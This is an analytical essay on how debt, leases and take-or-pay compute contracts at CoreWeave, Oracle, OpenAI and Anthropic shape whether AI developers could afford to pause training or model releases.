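CoreWeave is more tightly bound to keep expanding than its customers are, because they must pay for capacity only once CoreWeave delivers it. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts worth $132.5 billion in future revenue, which CoreWeave (2026) counts "subject to the satisfaction of delivery". CoreWeave had 1.7 gigawatts of power in use and more than 4.6 under contract. A customer can stop training without breaking its contract, but if CoreWeave stops building, it loses contracted revenue that it needs to pay for its sites.

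### The sell-off of October and November 2026

In October 2026, investors began to doubt that CoreWeave could carry its debts. Its shares fell 15.5% on October 14. By the end of that week, bonds it had sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield rose because the bonds' price fell. Buyers could get about 15% on these bonds, so CoreWeave would have had to offer something like that to sell new ones.

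The price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, rose too. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* reports that five years of cover on $100 of CoreWeave's debt cost more than $11 a year on October 15 before falling back to about $10.40. If lenders recovered 40% of their money in a default, sellers charging $10.40 would break even with a 17% chance of default each year, or about 61% over five years. ICE Data Services put the five-year chance at 60%. Sellers also want a reward for taking on the risk, so the true odds are probably lower, but the price still shows that investors are seriously alarmed. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, responded in a memo that the company's order backlog more than covers its debts.

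CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, reported on November 10, rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion. But its net interest expense of $846 million was about four times its operating income of $207 million, and it lost $709 million. An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) called the company "a structurally challenged business".

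Comparing interest with operating income makes CoreWeave look weaker than it is in the short run, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, the accounting charge for chips it has already bought. Before depreciation, and with some other adjustments, CoreWeave earned $2.26 billion, or 2.7 times its interest, so its existing chips are well worth running.

Principal is the bigger problem. The amount CoreWeave must repay in 2027 rose from $6.18 billion to $10.97 billion during the third quarter. If the company stopped growing on September 30 and kept earning $2.26 billion a quarter, it would earn $9.0 billion in a year and pay $3.4 billion in interest at the third-quarter rate. That would leave $5.6 billion for repayments, about half of what it owed, and it would have to borrow or raise the other $5.4 billion. This estimate is rough. The gap could be larger because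 interest is still rising and customers paid some of the revenue in advance, or smaller because sites that are nearly finished would soon add earnings.

Much of that principal is also outside the deal loans. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the 2027 total, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, is either owed by the parent company or owed to equipment suppliers that have given it credit. No customer contract is set aside to pay those creditors, so they depend on whatever cash the subsidiaries pass up to the parent after paying their own lenders.

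### Management's reply

CoreWeave told investors on November 10 that it would sell no more unsecured bonds (those without pledged assets behind them) at current yields, and its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said this would hold through 2027. This is a change from the first nine months of 2026, when its debt grew by $25.9 billion and $14.5 billion of the increase came from senior and convertible notes at the parent company, the kind of debt it now rules out.

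Management said that deal loans could finance 70% to 100% of the equipment for each contract, and that customers would provide about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. CoreWeave's own cash flow and supplier credit would cover most of the rest. Agrawal expected the parent company to raise less than $5 billion of debt through 2027.

Analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027. If deal loans covered 70% of that, it would need another $13.8 billion. The $9 billion from customers and $5 billion from parent-level debt would just cover this, leaving almost nothing for interest on the parent's bonds or for the 2027 principal that the deals do not cover. Customer prepayments can also reduce the deal loans, because where the loan terms are public, lenders count only the contract payments still to come. If the customer in the example had paid 40 of its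 140 in advance, the remaining 100 would support only about 71 of debt at a ratio of 1.40.

Shareholders liked the plan, and CoreWeave's shares rose 24.7% the next day, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026). Bondholders were less convinced. On November 25, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default rose by a record amount, implying a more than 70% chance of default within five years, and a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 yielded 18%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave's banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. But the deal loans were trading at around their full value.

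The gap between the two kinds of debt mostly reflects who gets paid first. Each new deal loan pledges more chips and another contract to new lenders, which leaves less for the bondholders if CoreWeave fails. But the bondholders would be even worse off if CoreWeave could not finance the contracts it has signed, so they may not want it to stop taking out these loans.

CoreWeave could still borrow this way in early December, when it sold a six-year loan of $4.35 billion through a special-purpose vehicle, with the chips that serve a Meta contract as collateral. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, and the interest rate was 3 points above the benchmark, a little lower than the banks had first proposed, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Its 2031 bonds were yielding 16.57% that week, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B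 for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026). Its 2032 bonds recovered to 79.25 cents on the dollar from 71.75 the week before. Insurance against a CoreWeave default became cheaper but still cost more than twice as much as in June.

### Whether the debt drove expansion or slowed it

CoreWeave did not slow its building during the sell-off. Its capital spending rose from $9.4 billion in the second quarter to $14.5 billion in the third, and on November 10 it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $2 billion, making the range $37 billion to $39 billion. Intrator says that "customer contracts come first, and investment follows", which is consistent with the company's loans requiring signed contracts.

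The debt does give CoreWeave a reason to finish what it has started. If it stopped, it would still owe the $10.97 billion and would lose the revenue from sites that customers have already agreed to pay for. Prepayments add to the pressure, because signing a new customer brings in cash at once, which helps with large repayments, but also obliges CoreWeave to build more. I count this as the best example so far of financing that pushes a company to expand, even though no covenant requires it to.

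It is weaker evidence that CoreWeave is gambling with its lenders' money. Owners are most tempted to gamble when they have little left to lose, and CoreWeave's shares were still worth about $27 billion on November 10. Investors had also put $3 billion of new equity into the company earlier in 2026, $2 billion of it from Nvidia, so debt overhang had not yet stopped new investment.

The sell-off changed which customers CoreWeave can afford to build capacity for. Lenders to loan 2.1 advance 90% of the equipment cost for one class of contract and 75% for another, which Cape Fear Advisors says reports have identified as Microsoft's and OpenAI's. With $1 billion of its own money, CoreWeave could equip $10 billion of capacity for Microsoft but only $4 billion for OpenAI. This mattered less while it could sell unsecured bonds to cover the rest. Without them, it can build more with its own money for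 customers with strong credit, which tend to be large companies with other businesses. AI developers that depend on selling their models may find it harder to get new capacity from CoreWeave, or may have to pay more of the cost in advance.

Lenders could restrict CoreWeave's growth further. KSL's *Private credit roundup* quotes a credit strategist who sees investors favoring data centers that are close to completion, and suggests that lenders may ask for stronger covenants and stricter limits on dependence on any one customer. Both would slow new sites more than half-finished ones. By early December, CoreWeave's creditors had begun to restrict how it grows, and it could pause new building if they refused to lend against its next contracts. A pause would affect a developer's training plans only indirectly.

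CoreWeave also depends on the developers. OpenAI has committed to spend around $22 billion with it. According to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, CoreWeave's shares fell by almost 8% on December 4 after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter.

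## Oracle and OpenAI: a chain of contracts resting on one customer

OpenAI accounts for nearly half of Oracle's signed orders, compared with at most about a sixth of CoreWeave's. Oracle built its business on database software, and it has less cash and a weaker credit rating than Microsoft or Meta. To supply OpenAI, it rents buildings from data center developers, who borrow most of the construction cost from banks and investment funds. If OpenAI paid less than Oracle expects, Oracle would have to find money for its own bills elsewhere. If it could not, the developers and their lenders would lose money too.

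### What OpenAI owes Oracle

OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). That averages about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November 2026.

Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders do not know how much OpenAI must pay if it uses less than planned, or what it would owe if it left. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* warns that many of OpenAI's promises to suppliers are upper limits, not guaranteed sales.

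Oracle's accounts suggest that much of this promise is binding. In September, Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion of "remaining performance obligations", meaning services that customers have signed for and Oracle has yet to deliver. US accounting rules generally exclude anything a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. JPMorgan estimates that the OpenAI contract makes up almost half of the total, according to *Oracle Aktie*. If that is right, OpenAI could not drop most of the contract without a substantial penalty. But Oracle does not publish OpenAI's share, so this conclusion depends on JPMorgan's estimate.

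If OpenAI paused training but could still pay, a take-or-pay contract would leave Oracle's income unchanged. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would have to cover its own bills in the meantime. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have a legal claim against an unprofitable company and would need to find other customers for its chips. Oracle's management says it can move AI capacity between customers within hours, according to Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. That would help if OpenAI left while computing capacity was scarce. But Oracle is building up to 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI, more than two and a half times what CoreWeave has running for all its customers, and few companies could take over that much at once.

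### What Oracle owes its landlords and lenders

At the end of November 2025, Oracle had signed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, according to an Oracle filing quoted by TechRadar. The leases run for 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's contract runs for about five.

If Oracle paid the $248 billion evenly over 17 years, or about $14.6 billion a year, it would pay $73 billion during the OpenAI contract and still owe $175 billion afterwards. These figures show only the rough scale of the mismatch, because some of the leases serve other customers and Oracle has probably signed more since. OpenAI could fulfill its contract and then decline to renew it, leaving Oracle with a decade of rent. Meta can leave Hyperion after four years by paying for the campus's lost value, but Oracle has not said whether its leases contain a similar option.

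Rent is also the smaller part of Oracle's costs, because chips cost more than buildings. In the fiscal year to May 2026, Oracle generated $32.0 billion from operations and spent $23.7 billion more than that on investment. It has borrowed much of the difference. Its long-term borrowings rose from $85.3 billion to $100.0 billion in the six months to November 2025. By December 2026, its debts including leases had reached about $167 billion and its credit rating was one step above junk, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*.

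In February 2026, Oracle announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion and said it did not expect to sell any bonds beyond that in the calendar year. In November it sold another $10 billion of bonds, some paying 8.65% a year, and about $10 billion of stock. Oracle then announced that it had all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract, and CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* quotes the company as saying that its funding, including credit from suppliers, "is in place".

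Oracle had told investors that it would raise no more than $20 billion from capital markets between fiscal 2027 and 2030, beyond a stock sale it had already completed, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). The November sale appears to have used up that allowance. Oracle expects its investments to start paying for themselves in the first half of 2028. Until then, it would have to cover any shortfall with money from suppliers or customers, or raise more than it had promised investors. A long pause in OpenAI's releases in 2027 would therefore affect Oracle when it had little room to borrow.

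Most of the large AI contracts Oracle signed in early 2026 require the customer to pay for the chips in advance or supply them, which is more than Oracle asked of earlier customers. These prepayments and chips total $75 billion, according to BTW Media. If a customer that had already paid for its chips paused, it would bear more of the cost and Oracle would bear less.

### What the developers owe their lenders

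OpenAI's sites are part of Stargate, a data center program that President Trump announced in January 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Developers own the sites, Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI is the subtenant, according to *Oracle's Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from spring 2026 carried by Hindustan Times. Crusoe borrowed about $10 billion for the original site at Abilene, Texas. Vantage Data Centers borrowed $38 billion for campuses in Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin, and STACK Infrastructure raised about $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico.

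None of this $66 billion appears on Oracle's balance sheet. The banks structured the debt as short-term construction loans that could be spread among many institutions. A developer has to replace such a loan with longer-term finance when it falls due, and the terms would depend on what lenders thought of Oracle at the time.

| Who pays whom | What is public | If OpenAI uses less or pays late | If OpenAI stops paying | What is undisclosed |
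|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays Oracle | About $300 billion over about five years | Oracle loses any payment the contract does not guarantee, and waits for late ones | Oracle can sue OpenAI and look for other customers | Minimum payments and the cost of leaving |
| Oracle pays developers | Leases of 15 to 19 years | Oracle owes the same rent | Oracle owes the same rent, but might ask for less | Rights to leave early and any guarantees |
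| Developers pay lenders | $66 billion of loans for four sites | Nothing changes while Oracle pays | Lenders lose only if Oracle cannot pay and the site is worth less than the loan | Recourse and most covenants |

A bank that has lent against a Stargate building has a contract with the developer, not with OpenAI, so it cannot demand that OpenAI keep training. If OpenAI paused training, Oracle's promise to pay rent would protect the bank.

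### Lenders reach their limit at Abilene

Banks and funds usually cap how much they will lend against a single tenant. By late 2025 many of them had reached their cap for Oracle, and JPMorgan and other banks struggled for months to sell the loans they had already made. Vantage eventually found more than 50 lenders for its two campuses. But when Crusoe wanted to expand the Abilene complex, lenders balked at financing it with Oracle as the tenant, so Crusoe leased the expansion to Microsoft, Hindustan Times reports.

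The lenders therefore decided who got the capacity, but did not stop its construction. Unlike in Myers's debt overhang, it was the lenders who refused, partly because they already had so much at risk with one company. The cap limits new loans but does not require repayment of old ones, so it can make Oracle pause building without affecting sites that are already financed.

A large bond buyer can sometimes replace banks as the lender. The developer Related Digital chose Bank of America to arrange financing for a Michigan campus with Oracle as its tenant, partly because the bank had lent less against Oracle than its rivals had. Related Digital then decided to sell bonds instead of taking out construction loans, and PIMCO agreed to buy many of them.

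### What OpenAI has promised in total

OpenAI's totals have changed both in size and in what they measure. In November 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In December, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) put OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

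| Date | Total | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Commitments, as Altman described them |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Planned spending on computing |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | To the end of the decade | Commitments OpenAI has signed up for |
| December 2026 | More than $730 billion | Contracts of five to eight years | Promises to five suppliers, many of them upper limits |

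The fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may overstate the cut, because the two totals cover different periods. If OpenAI had meant to spend the $1.4 trillion evenly, about $875 billion of it would have fallen in the first five years, so the cut over a comparable period was nearly a third. It was smaller still if OpenAI expected to spend most of the money later. The later rise to $750 billion may reflect new contracts, a different definition or both.

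As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI did not have to break a contract to make the change. Much of the $1.4 trillion was still open to revision, so a rival would have been wrong to take the figure as proof that OpenAI could not slow down.

Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI shrank in a similar way. In September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent, not a final contract, under which Nvidia would invest in stages as OpenAI brought 10 gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity into use. Pausing construction would have delayed the next payment, which would have given OpenAI a financial reason to keep building. This would have been a weaker incentive than a penalty of the same size, because OpenAI would have given up shares for the money. In early 2026 Nvidia instead put $30 billion into a larger OpenAI funding round, and its co-founder Jensen Huang said the company would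 probably not invest the full $100 billion.

If OpenAI's remaining $750 billion in commitments fell evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, it would owe about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its annualized revenue. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover about eight months of those payments.

Pausing model releases would make this harder. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stalled in October and November, largely because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2, according to people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Two months is a short period, but the stall suggests that OpenAI's growth depends on releasing better models as well as on having enough capacity to run the old ones.

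This fits the earlier example of a developer that can pay its suppliers only if its next model succeeds, and whose owners therefore prefer to scale. However, OpenAI's owners still have a great deal to lose from a reckless gamble, since the company is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. That valuation depends on expected growth, though, and OpenAI had earlier hoped to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

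### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter shows how a late site affects the chain of contracts. STACK, a unit of Blue Owl, is building the New Mexico campus for Oracle, which will use it to supply OpenAI. Oracle designed the campus to draw 2.45 gigawatts, and the developers have put its full value at up to $165 billion. About 20 banks lent $18 billion for construction in 2025.

The campus needs its own power plant, which will use thousands of fuel cells running on natural gas. Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, reported in August that the state had twice refused the route of the pipeline that would supply the gas. The pipeline's completion slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. The plant also lacked an air quality permit.

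On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice over delays in getting power to the site. A force majeure clause can excuse or postpone a party's duties when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing them. Oracle was not trying to leave the project, but it could postpone its rent by three years if both sides agreed that the clause applied, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Oracle would still pay some costs in the meantime and owe rent for the full term later.

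A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that the project was a year late. Oracle denied any delay and said that companies often send such notices on large projects. The two accounts may partly reflect different definitions of lateness, since Oracle could reserve a right to postpone payment before accepting that the site would be late.

A delay would cost the landlord money even if Oracle eventually paid all the rent. At an interest rate of 8%, rent that arrives a year late is worth about 7% less, and rent three years late about 21% less. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. If the lease was originally worth $21 billion, the sum of that money and the bank loan, a one-year delay would cost about $1.6 billion, roughly half of Blue Owl's stake, ignoring the interim costs that Oracle would cover. On the same assumptions, a three-year delay would cost about $4.3 billion,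 which would wipe out the stake, and the banks would also lose money.

Lenders reacted before anyone knew which delay was more likely. Debt tied to the project traded below 90 cents on the dollar, although the notice did not put the loan in default. Peck (2026) reports in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt hit a record and that its bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents. Investors also demanded more interest on debt for other data centers leased to Oracle, but the increase had partly reversed by the end of the day.

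SB Energy, which is developing a campus in Ohio to serve OpenAI, postponed its stock market listing the same week. A person close to its financing told Reuters that the notice was affecting talks about other data center loans, including SB Energy's. Reuters did not report that the notice caused the postponement. Rising interest rates and growing doubts about AI debt might have been enough to cause it.

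Some investors found the notice reassuring. Peck quotes a portfolio manager who thinks a tenant should not pay for a building that does not exist. Oracle's bondholders gain if Oracle can delay paying its landlords, while the landlords' lenders lose. Both groups' bonds fell in price that day, which suggests that investors worried more about Oracle's prospects than they valued its freedom to delay.

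STACK kept building, and in mid-October more than 4,000 workers were on the site. The data center buildings were nearly finished, but work on the power plant had not started, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). New modeling had roughly doubled the estimate of the plant's pollution levels, and the official in charge of the permit had moved a public hearing from September to December 7.

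Oracle was also considering trucking in gas, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). It already does this at a site near Salt Lake City. Oracle would have had little reason to consider this if it were looking for an excuse to abandon the campus. But trucked gas would not solve the problem of the missing permit. In November the power developer gave up its right to a decision by November 23 so that regulators could finish their review instead of rejecting the application, according to Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*.

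The buildings are nearly complete, so the developer has a reason to finish them even though the permit is uncertain. Oracle is less committed because it can delay buying chips for a campus that has no electricity. Waiting could save it from a bad purchase. Jupiter was due to open in 2028, and in Matsuoka's scenarios, data center capacity delivered in 2028 and 2029 is the most likely to lose money if demand is lower than expected. He estimates that the use of AI models would have to roughly double every year for four years to keep the planned capacity profitable.

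### Who would oppose a pause, and who would bargain

The market's reaction to OpenAI's revenue shortfall gives a rough idea of how many companies would lose from a pause that cut OpenAI's growth. On December 4, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the shortfall, Oracle's shares fell 9.4%. Shares in Cerebras, a chip company whose contract with OpenAI is worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue, fell 17.7%. SoftBank fell by as much as 10%, and the memory chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix by more than 6%. These shares fell even though OpenAI had not missed a payment or cancelled anything.

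*AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) adds insurers to the list of companies that could lose if one part of these financing arrangements failed. All of these companies would have a reason to argue against a pause before it began, and some could appeal to politicians. Oracle told officials near Project Jupiter that the campus would bring New Mexico $13 billion in economic benefits. But the research firm Data Center Watch counted 45 data center projects, worth $68 billion, that faced community opposition in the second quarter of 2026.

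Once a pause had started, the same companies might do better by renegotiating. Suppose OpenAI owes Oracle 60 a year. Oracle pays 40 a year for rent, chips and debt whatever happens, and another 5 to run the site, so it earns 15. If the pause leaves OpenAI able to pay only 45, Oracle could insist on the full 60, but OpenAI would default and Oracle would have to find other customers.

| What other customers would pay | Oracle's result if OpenAI defaults | Oracle's result if it accepts 45 | Oracle's better choice |
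|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 0 | Let OpenAI go |
| 30 | −15 | 0 | Accept 45 |
| 15 | −30 | 0 | Accept 45 |

If OpenAI paused alone while other companies were short of capacity, Oracle could replace it as a customer and lose only 5 a year. If the whole industry slowed down, Oracle would lose more, but it would also have a much stronger reason to accept a lower payment. Its threat to hold OpenAI to the full price would then not be credible, like the incumbent's threat in Dixit's model. OpenAI could foresee this, so the contract would deter a pause less than its face value suggests. But Oracle would accept less only if it believed that OpenAI could not pay, because a developer with $130 billion in the bank could claim to be short of money to get a discount.

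Oracle would earn nothing on the new terms and, given its current debts, would need relief too. It would have to ask its landlords for lower or later rent, and they would need their lenders' consent. Jupiter's loan comes from about 20 banks, Vantage's two campuses have more than 50 lenders, and the Michigan campus has bondholders. Each group would gain if another group made the concession, and none of them can bargain with OpenAI directly. A deal that left most of them better off could therefore take many months to negotiate, which is a problem if the pause is meant to last only a few.

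## Anthropic: fixed compute bills and a call for a slower pace

OpenAI has published little about what it would owe if it slowed down. Anthropic has published more, because it filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. It has also argued openly for a slower pace. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. If contracts commit a developer to keep scaling even when it publicly favors slowing down, it should be possible to see how in Anthropic's contracts.

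Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), came with 33 exhibits, including some of the company's largest contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic blacked out large parts of them, such as chip prices and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding.

### Four totals for one company's contracts

Press reports have put Anthropic's commitments at $417 billion, $518 billion, $807 billion and $895 billion. The totals differ because the reports count different contracts at different dates.

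CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Reuters took the $518 billion figure from a confidential draft of the prospectus. The figure covers six partners: $161.2 billion for chips leased from Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI arm and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic must pay the first four amounts, which come to $413.7 billion or 80% of the total, almost whatever happens.

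The $417 billion is probably an updated total for that 80%. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* describes it as money Anthropic owes regardless of how its business is doing. The public prospectus raised the Google minimum to $114.5 billion, which brings the total for the same four contracts to $417.1 billion.

*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explains that the *New York Times* reached $807 billion by adding up every contract in the October prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the contracts and gets $782–807 billion. This total includes the most that Anthropic might pay under contracts it can leave, and an estimated $125–150 billion for tensor processing units (TPUs, the AI chips Google designs) that suppliers would deliver from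 2028 to 2031.

Anthropic reported the $895.4 billion in an amendment it filed on November 2. About $320 billion of it is purchase commitments and the rest is leases, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. The later TPU deliveries and the AMD deal probably account for most of that. Without those two, the contracts on Tom's Hardware's list add up to $637 billion, so the amendment includes about $258 billion not on the list. Some of the difference is probably rent for data center buildings, since payments continue until 2045 and none of the listed contracts runs past 2036.

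### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. The yearly figures below divide each contract's total evenly over its term, except SpaceX's, which is the full monthly rate times twelve.

| Supplier | Amount | Average per year | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
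|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $32 billion | After five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $11 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
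| SpaceX's AI arm | Up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The Amazon contract is a typical take-or-pay deal. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion by April 2036, it must pay Amazon the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains.

The SpaceX contract is worth up to $120.5 billion but commits Anthropic to much less than the Amazon contract does. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would pay for about three more months, or $9.3 billion at the full rate, and avoid the rest. But SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice, and it develops its own AI models, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it most needed it.

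Anthropic could exit about $155 billion of the $637 billion in contracts. This consists of the SpaceX deal and $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda. Either side can end that part of the Lambda deal if Lambda does not secure a building in time. Anthropic is committed to the other $482 billion, about three-quarters of the total, as long as the suppliers deliver. The table in the November amendment sorts obligations into leases and purchases, so it does not show how much of the $895.4 billion Anthropic could avoid.

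### A year of bills

Anthropic reportedly has to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the year from September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which comes to $67.8 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the contract payments alone would exceed it by $2 billion.

Anthropic also has costs other than compute. Its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, so it spent about $17.5 billion in the quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost $10 billion of that, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The other $7.5 billion comes to about $30 billion a year, so Anthropic would need roughly $100 billion of revenue to cover all its costs.

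It could reach that level soon. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, and another such rise would bring it to $99.5 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be short by about $32 billion over the year. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover that gap for four years if its bills stayed the same, but they will grow as suppliers deliver more.

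Under an agreement with Broadcom, Anthropic can also pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent in notes (IOUs it will repay later) instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. A pause would lead to the higher rate only if it caused a breach. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion after three years at 9%, and to $1.47 billion at 13%. The notes would therefore let Anthropic delay paying for a pause, but it would owe more in the end.

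### Buying a year too early

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that a developer has to order computing capacity long before it knows what it will earn. He added that a company that orders for very fast growth could go bankrupt if the growth comes just a year late.

Suppose a developer earns 60 this year and expects to earn 180 next year, so it signs contracts for 120 of computing. If the growth comes a year late, it will still earn 60 but owe 120 before paying its staff, which can destroy the company. A more cautious developer might order 70, and if demand did triple, it would only lose some customers to rivals and grow more slowly.

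Anthropic's fixed compute bills are a better argument against pausing than the money it has already spent. A release pause that held back growth for a year would have much the same effect as ordering compute a year too early. Contracts that were sensible while the company was growing quickly could ruin it if it chose to stop growing. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*).

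### If Anthropic stopped training

A training pause would not immediately reduce Anthropic's revenue, and it might improve the company's finances for a while. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and its own use of Claude. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could probably use much of the freed capacity to serve them.

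Anthropic could also stop renting capacity at short notice. It spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts, and said this was a main cause of its operating loss. If it could have served the same customers without that capacity, it would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion.

These savings would be smaller in practice. Much of the computing Anthropic does not use for customers goes to research, some of which would continue during a pause, and not every training cluster is well suited to serving customers. Still, the contracts Anthropic can't cancel give it little reason to keep training, because it would owe the same amount either way and could use the chips for something else. Anthropic halted some of its training for a few weeks in the summer of 2026.

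A long training pause would eventually become a release pause, because the company would run out of new models to release.

### If Anthropic stopped releasing models

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. The figure shows that customers switch quickly when something better is available, so Anthropic's losses from a six-month release pause would depend on what rivals released in the meantime. The loss wouldn't necessarily reach 80% of revenue, because many customers of the new models had moved from older versions of Claude and could keep using the newest one during a pause.

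Many of Anthropic's customers could leave easily because their contracts let them use less or stop at short notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than a sixth of the $69.8 billion it owes in the coming year. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. Open models, which anyone can download, trail closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI figures that TechCentral.ie cites. After a six-month pause, many customers could find a free model about as good as the Claude model they were paying for.

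The third quarter offers some evidence of what happens when Anthropic falls behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks its models compared poorly with OpenAI's for part of that quarter. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to under 50%, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. A few weak months did not drive many customers away. However, Anthropic was still releasing models, so a full release pause would probably be worse.

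The table gives a rough estimate of how long Anthropic's cash would last. It starts with $132 billion in cash and assumes that costs other than the contracts stay at $30 billion a year. The contracts cost $69.8 billion in the first year and $103 billion in the second, though the second-year figure falls to $66 billion if Anthropic has left the SpaceX contract by then.

| Revenue during the pause | Cash after one year | Cash after two years, keeping the SpaceX capacity | Cash after two years, having left the SpaceX contract |
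|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | $100 billion | $35 billion | $72 billion |
| Falls by a quarter | $83 billion | About zero | $38 billion |
| Falls by half | $66 billion | −$33 billion | $4 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic could afford to stop releasing models for a year even if it lost half its revenue. It could barely survive a second year, and only by leaving the SpaceX contract. The estimate leaves out smaller contracts that would raise the second year's bills. It also leaves out the Broadcom notes and any new funding, which would help. Some costs, such as the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling Claude, would fall with revenue.

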